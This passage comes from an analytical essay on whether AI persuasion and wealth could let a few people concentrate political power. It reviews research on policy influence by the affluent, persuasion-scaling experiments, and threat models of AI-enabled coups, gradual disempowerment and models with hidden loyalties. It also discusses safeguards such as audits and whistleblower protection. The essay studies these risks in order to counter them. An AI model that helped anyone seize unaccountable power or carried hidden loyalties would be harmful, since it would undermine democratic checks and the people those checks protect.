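In an older exchange, Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where the rich and the middle diverge, policy ends up about where it would be if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that the distinction between getting a policy and causing it matters, because people who benefit only by coincidence lose out once the powerful change their minds. None of the work discussed here examines where people's opinions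 came from. The surveys would show the same 90 per cent agreement whether rich owners had talked the middle class into agreeing with them or the two groups had reached similar views independently.

The affluent people in these studies are also much less wealthy than the actors in the argument about AI. Enns notes that the 90th percentile was a family income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together. Gilens and Page suspect that multimillionaires and billionaires have much of the influence they detected, but their data don't measure those people's preferences separately.

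### What happens in more unequal societies

If wealth consistently gave people more influence over policy, the rich should get their way more often as a country becomes more unequal. Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, tested this with about 3,000 policy proposals from 30 European countries between 1978 and 2017. For each proposal, they measured the share of an income group that favoured the change if the government made it, or opposed the change if the government didn't. This share averaged 57.1 per cent for the top fifth of earners, 55.1 for the middle and 53.7 for the bottom fifth.

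That 3.4-point gap is small but persistent, and high earners did better in 92 per cent of the years covered. This may be partly because they were slightly less keen on change, so government inaction suits them slightly more often.

Persson and Sundell found no significant link between the size of the gap and economic inequality, which counts against the loop. But their test, which compared each country with itself over time, was imprecise. If their inequality index runs from 0 to 1, as the size of their estimates suggests, the results are compatible with a 0.05 rise in inequality narrowing the gap by 1.7 points or widening it by 1.1. They also found no effect of campaign finance rules, but they measured only whether parties had to disclose donations, not whether the law limited donations. Their high-income group, the top fifth of earners, is also even broader than Gilens and Page's affluent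 group.

### Influence that doesn't need public opinion

Money can influence policy through lobbying without changing what anyone outside government believes. A company can draft a bill, brief officials or support a friendly legislator's campaign on a subject that few voters follow. Gilens and Page found that interest groups' positions strongly predicted policy, even though those positions had almost no correlation (0.04) with those of average citizens. Enns found that business groups' positions still predicted policy after he accounted for public opinion.

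For someone who wants a tax exemption, lobbying is probably both cheaper and more reliable than persuading the public. Lobbying works less well when voters are following the issue, as they now are with data centres, and a campaign to change their minds then becomes worth paying for. AI may also help lobbyists, by writing briefings or predicting how a legislator will react. Any power gained that way is evidence that AI benefits the wealthy, but not that it does so by letting them dominate the information environment.

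### How much other accounts rely on persuasion

Accounts of how AI could concentrate power differ in how much they depend on persuasion. Persuasion is central to a 2020 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued that AI built to persuade could badly damage a society's ability to reason collectively before anyone had built AI with general human abilities.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, which Hadshar wrote for Forethought in 2025 with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, is about a small group using AI to seize power. 80,000 Hours describes similar coups, which depend mainly on who commands the AI systems and so could succeed without convincing the public. Persuasion matters more in a rarer variant, in which someone with an overwhelming lead in AI uses superhuman strategy and argument to persuade others to give up power.

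Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions come to rely on AI instead of on them. This process requires no plot or persuasion, and 80,000 Hours points out that it could end with no humans in control, not even rich ones, whereas power concentration by definition leaves some people in charge.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future somewhere between these. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people read and believe. Most people go along with this because they are getting richer, whereas other accounts rely more on propaganda to explain why people comply.

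### From influence to power nobody can check

Suppose a billionaire uses his newspapers and a chatbot to win a tax cut that most voters had opposed. Voters can still elect a government that repeals it. Rivals can fund his opponents, journalists can expose what he did, and his employees can leave. Ordinary influence like this may be unfair and harmful, but other people can reverse it.

For his influence to become power that nobody can check, it would have to extend from tax to most of the decisions that matter and survive a lost election. His opponents would have to lose the means to organise, and the officials, soldiers and engineers who carry out decisions would have to be unable or unwilling to refuse. Taking over one institution wouldn't be enough because, as 80,000 Hours says, no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today.

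Persuasion could help most with the first of these changes, and perhaps with the second. A leader who wins one close election can use the office to weaken the courts, the press and the electoral authorities. Democracies sometimes decline into dictatorship this way, but 80,000 Hours describes it as rare, and coups in mature democracies hardly ever happen. An attempt would also need many officials to cooperate after the election, and a chatbot aimed at voters wouldn't secure their cooperation.

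A ruler who needs people to staff factories, offices and the army has to keep enough of them willing to serve. If automation replaced them, strikes and uprisings would lose most of their force. Economic dependence and control over armed force would then decide who held power, and public opinion would matter less because rulers would depend less on the public's cooperation.

### Access to the best models

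Wealthy people can't buy access to AI systems that companies won't sell. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models they haven't released to the public, and expects access to the best systems to narrow if those systems become more dangerous or competition weakens. Restricting access can be sensible, since it keeps dangerous capabilities away from criminals, but it could also leave a few executives or officials with capabilities that even the richest donors couldn't buy.

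For persuasion alone, exclusive access to a stronger model may give only a limited advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with 100 times as much computing power adds about 3.2 points to a persuasive effect that averaged 9.4. A rival with the weaker model could make up the difference by holding about a third more conversations. The team also made an open model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as GPT-4o was in August 2024, which suggests that open models needn't lag far behind in persuasion. But this result is weak evidence about how far they trail the newest systems, and it doesn't cover skills such as hacking or AI research.

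Exclusive access looks more valuable for getting things done without other people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who runs something that large has to keep enough people willing to take part, and staff can object, as OpenAI's did to Greg Brockman's political donations. A company that could replace most of its workforce with its own unreleased AI would be free of that restraint, but a billionaire without such a system would still have to hire people.

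The very richest can avoid depending on AI companies by owning one. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that xAI's Grok 4 cost $480 million to train, more than any earlier model. Musk is rich enough to pay that himself, so his wealth can secure his access, but a donor with $50 million has to depend on what the AI companies choose to offer.

This advantage could grow suddenly if AI systems learned to do AI research, because each generation would help build the next and the leading company might pull away from the rest. In that case, scaling estimates from today's models could be a poor guide to how persuasive the leader's system would be. But the feedback might be weak, or competitors might start only a few months later and stay close.

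### Objections to the catastrophic version

There may be a low limit on how far persuasion can shift people's views. 80,000 Hours accepts that people's defences may already be quite good and that AI may not improve much on human persuaders. The experiments so far are consistent with a limit, because even the most persuasive combination that Hackenburg and colleagues modelled moved opinion by only about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and such effects fade. But not all catastrophic scenarios depend on strong persuasion. Secrecy, speed and control over automated systems would still favour a small group even if every advert failed. A single conversation is also a poor test of how much an AI adviser could influence someone who consults it every day for years, and nobody has studied such use for long enough.

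Rich people also oppose one another. *Polarization of the Rich* reports that rich and stock-owning American voters now split roughly evenly between the two main parties. That evidence is about well-off voters, who far outnumber billionaires, but the AI industry's election spending was divided too. Most people with power would lose out if a rival took control, so they have good reasons to prevent it. Rivalry protects less reliably on issues where their interests coincide, such as taxes on wealth. It can also make a seizure of power more likely, because people who think a competitor is about to seize power may try to do so first.

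Existing institutions might adapt before power became extremely concentrated. Courts, regulators, the press and voters all have their own power to protect, and ordinary regulation might be enough to spread the gains from automation and prevent the misuse of large AI workforces. Whether they would act in time depends on how fast AI develops and how much of that development they are allowed to see. A legislature that takes three years to pass a law might be too slow to deal with a company that secretly doubled its abilities every few months, even if it could deal with a media merger.

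AI could also help citizens check claims, compare politicians' promises with their records and find others who share their interests. A person with a good assistant might be harder to fool than any past newspaper reader. This works only if the assistant doesn't share the bias of the claims it checks. Consulting several assistants helps, but less than it might seem, because the main AI systems tend to cite the same news outlets. An open model running on the user's own computer is harder for a company to slant after release, but it may already be biased by its training.

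The objection about countermeasures is probably the hardest to answer. Giving officials more control over AI companies makes it less likely that a company will seize power, but can make it easier for officials to do so. Publicity about the risk can also give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, as 80,000 Hours admits. 80,000 Hours therefore favours measures that would be hard for any one actor to exploit, such as protecting whistleblowers, auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies, including Congress and outside auditors, access to the most capable models. Even measures like these involve trade-offs. For example, tighter security inside AI companies makes it harder for an insider to tamper with a model, but it also slows the spread of the technology to everyone else.
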